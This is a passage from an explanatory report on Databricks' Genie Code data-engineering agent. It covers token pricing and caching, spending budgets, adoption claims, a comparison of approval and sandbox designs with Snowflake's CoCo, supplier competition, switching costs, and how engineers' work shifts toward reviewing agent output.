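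Two techniques reduce the cost. The first is a prompt cache, which lets the model provider reuse its processing of text it has already received. Genie Code still sends the earlier part of the chat, but at a much lower price. For Claude Opus 5.5, Databricks' *Proprietary Foundation Model Serving* lists 57.143 DBUs per million tokens of new input, 71.429 for writing text to the cache and 2.857 for reading it back. At 7 cents per DBU, these come to $4, $5 and $0.20 per million tokens.

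If Genie Code used this model at these prices, the input for the 20-turn chat would cost $1.68 without a cache. With a cache, it would cost about $0.28, made up of $0.20 to write 40,000 tokens and about $0.08 to read 380,000. Splitting the work into four chats would then save only about 6 cents. In practice the cache saves less, because cached text expires. An engineer who returns to a long chat after lunch may have to pay for all of it again as new input.

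The second technique is summarizing. Suppose Genie Code replaces the first ten turns, which contain 20,000 tokens, with a 2,000-token summary. Genie Code then sends 240,000 tokens in total over the 20 turns, plus about 20,000 to write the summary. But the summary may omit a detail that matters later, such as an instruction to leave out staff purchases.

Databricks' *Genie consumption guide* says that starting a new chat for each task is the most effective way to save. It also recommends turning off unused MCP servers, because their tool descriptions take up space in every turn. For work that a team repeats, a skill with a ready-made script can replace a long series of turns with one. Autocomplete and Quick Fix don't use any of the allowance.

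### Budgets

Administrators can set a monthly limit shared by all users and daily or monthly limits for each user. When spending reaches a limit, Databricks can send an alert, block further paid use, or both. In the company's example, a workspace has a shared limit of $5,000. Most users may spend $100 each, members of one group $200 each, and "power users" $300 each.

Databricks' *Genie cost and budgets FAQ* says that a user's highest limit applies within a budget and the lowest applies across budgets. Someone in both groups therefore gets the higher limit, $300, but if a second budget limits her to $150, Databricks blocks her at $150. The shared pool also caps everyone's combined spending. If 60 people each spend $84, the pool is empty and everyone loses access to paid use, although nobody has reached $100.

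Databricks gives conflicting advice about this risk. Its setup instructions recommend that administrators block only individual users, while its consumption guide suggests blocking everyone when the shared pool runs out. A company that wants both protections could set the shared block well above its expected spending and add an earlier alert so that it has time to react.

Spending can exceed any of these limits. Databricks enforces them using an estimate of recent spending, so it may block a user slightly early or late, and it lets running requests finish. Someone with 15 average tasks under way when she reaches her limit could go up to about $8 over. Genie budgets also exclude computing costs, which is a larger gap, because a user can stay within her $100 while her agent's queries cost several times as much.

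In the deployments Databricks has observed, a small fraction of users account for most of the spending. A budget based on the average user would therefore be too low for the heaviest users and too high for nearly everyone else. Databricks suggests monitoring use for 30 days before setting individual limits.

### How widely customers use it

In June 2026, Powell and colleagues wrote that the Genie products had grown more than tenfold in a year and that 90% of Databricks customers used them. Both figures cover the whole family, including the tools for business users, so neither measures use of Genie Code alone. Powell and colleagues don't say whether the growth was in users, requests or something else. They also don't say what counts as a customer using the products, and one employee trying one of them may be enough.

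The figures also date from before Databricks began charging for Genie Code. People will try a free tool on tasks they wouldn't pay to use it for. The number of users who exceed their allowance would be better evidence of demand, and Databricks could calculate it from its billing records. The company's remark about heavy users suggests that, at many of the 90%, a few people use Genie heavily and a large majority use it only occasionally.

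Databricks has also published statements from customers, including Bosch, Danfoss, SiriusXM and Repsol. These show that companies have used the product and that some of their employees like it. Moritz Schiek of Bosch, who uses it every day, said that it had "completely changed how I work". His comment that the new full-page version "would" help him was an expectation.

There is little independent evidence about Genie Code. In *Databricks Bets On AI Agents For Autonomous Data Engineering With Genie Code* (2026), the analyst firm Verdantix advised caution about the launch test until someone outside Databricks had confirmed it. Verdantix considered the combination of permissions, lineage and company context a real improvement for existing Databricks customers, but thought that much of Genie Code repackages features the platform already had. It expected Genie Code to attract more users within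 those companies rather than new customers.

A productivity study would need to compare similar teams with and without the agent, and count finished work that people use. Counting lines of code or chats would favor the agent even if engineers later threw most of the code away. Customers can already link Genie Code's activity to its cost, but they would have to measure the value of the results themselves.

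### Snowflake and other competitors

Snowflake, which also sells a platform for storing and analyzing data, offers the closest equivalent to Genie Code. Its agent CoCo, formerly Cortex Code, works in Snowflake's web interface, in a desktop app and from the command line. Genie Code works mainly inside the Databricks workspace, although Databricks' billing records also list a command-line version.

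| | Genie Code | CoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | The user's permissions in Unity Catalog | Role-based permissions on every Snowflake query |
| Default for approvals | A classifier decides, for new users | The user approves new or risky actions |
| Classifier mode | Recommended | Optional, in preview |
| Scheduled work | The classifier always decides | Can stop and wait for a person |

The two companies differ most on approvals. Users of both agents can give a tool standing approval, but Snowflake ties approval of a SQL command to the exact text the user saw. If the bakery's engineer approves a command that counts receipts, CoCo should ask again before running one that deletes them. Snowflake also lets users turn off nearly all approvals, which is riskier than auto-approve because no classifier checks the actions. Administrators can disable that option for the whole company.

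For overnight work, Snowflake recommends keeping the default approvals and accepting that a run may stall. The bakery would then miss its morning report, but a wrong approval could delete one of its tables. To avoid stalls, Snowflake suggests running the task once by hand and approving the tools it needs, so that later runs continue without asking. That first review is important because nobody may check the later runs.

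CoCo's desktop and command-line versions can work on files on the engineer's own computer, which is useful for projects outside Snowflake. This access is also a risk, because by default CoCo runs scripts there without a sandbox. Snowflake offers an optional sandbox for terminal commands and runs the web version in a sandbox.

Microsoft's data platform, Fabric, has separate AI assistants for different jobs. In March 2026, Verdantix said they help with tasks and troubleshooting but work less independently than Genie Code. It listed Dataiku, DataRobot and Domino Data Lab as alternatives for companies that want to manage models across several platforms. These products have probably changed since, as Genie Code has.

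For most companies, where their data is stored will narrow the choice before they compare features. A business with all its tables in Snowflake would have little reason to move them to Databricks for a somewhat better agent, and the public tests don't establish which agent is better.

### Suppliers that also compete

Genie Code depends on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their own general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. When an engineer uses Genie Code, one of these companies supplies the model, but Databricks has the direct relationship with the user. If she connects Claude Code to Databricks instead, Anthropic has that relationship, though Databricks still earns money from the computing that runs her queries.

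Databricks' and Anthropic's products also overlap outside programming. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign* that Anthropic released a set of office tools, including a spreadsheet application, on November 10. Databricks launched its always-on Genie the next day. Oreskovic writes that AI has become indispensable to programmers, but companies are still experimenting with it in other jobs, where the return is less clear.

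Having two suppliers gives Databricks some protection. Its list prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 are identical for short inputs, so it could move work between them without a large change in price. It also sells models from Google and xAI, and could in principle add one of them to Genie Code. But a supplier that keeps its best model for its own agent, or offers its agent at a loss, could hurt Databricks.

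Databricks bases its charges for Genie Code on the underlying model use, so customers pay less when models get cheaper. For example, Databricks charges 20% less per token for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. But users choose an effort level and Genie Code selects the model, so the price of the same task can also rise if Databricks switches to a more expensive model.

### How hard it is to leave

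A customer can move its data elsewhere fairly easily. Tech Jack Solutions' *Databricks Pricing Explained* notes that the data sits in the customer's own cloud storage in open formats, which other software can read. Instructions and skills are mostly text files, so a company could give them to another agent with some editing.

Other parts are harder to move. Genie Code's memory and the learned snippets in the Genie Ontology are useful because they reflect how a particular company uses Databricks. The company's pipelines may also rely on Databricks functions such as AutoCDC, which replace much longer hand-written programs. A company that leaves may have to write those programs and test them against late and duplicate changes.

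Agents could also make leaving Databricks easier. Databricks uses them to convert code from competitors' systems, and competitors can use them to convert Databricks code. Business definitions, such as whether revenue includes refunds, would still need attention, so the important ones are worth recording in a form that doesn't depend on any agent.

Long contracts can also tie a customer to Databricks. Customers who commit to spending a set amount get lower prices, but may owe the full amount even if they use less. Because Genie Code's costs vary so much between users, a company should have several months of its own cost figures before including Genie Code in such a commitment.

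### From writing code to reviewing it

Databricks told SiliconANGLE at the launch that data professionals would increasingly supervise agents instead of writing code. Hanlin Tang, its chief technology officer for neural networks, said he used to write a lot of code to clean tables and fill in missing values, and that Genie Code now does much of this "grungy work", leaving him more time for machine learning. Ken Wong said the biggest gains come from maintenance as well as development, because keeping pipelines running is a large part of data teams' work.

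Both men work for the company that sells the product, and neither gave measurements. Their account is plausible for repetitive work, but the time an engineer saves depends on how long she spends checking. In Databricks' July test, the agent succeeded 76.6% of the time. At that rate, if a task takes an hour by hand and the engineer redoes every failed task herself, she spends an average of 14 minutes per task on redoing work. The agent then saves time only if writing the request and reviewing the result take less than 46 minutes.

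That calculation assumes that she recognizes every failure. She can spot a misspelled column name in seconds, but properly reviewing a revenue figure whose correct value isn't known may take nearly as long as the original work, and a quick review may miss a mistake.

Routine cleaning also involves decisions that are easy to overlook. If the York shop's tills were offline for an afternoon, an agent might fill the gap with average sales. That could be sensible for a forecast of flour orders but wrong for the accounts. An engineer with Tang's experience would probably know to ask which the table is for. Someone who has only reviewed an agent's code may find it harder to learn when to ask, so companies have a reason to let new engineers do some of the cleaning by hand.
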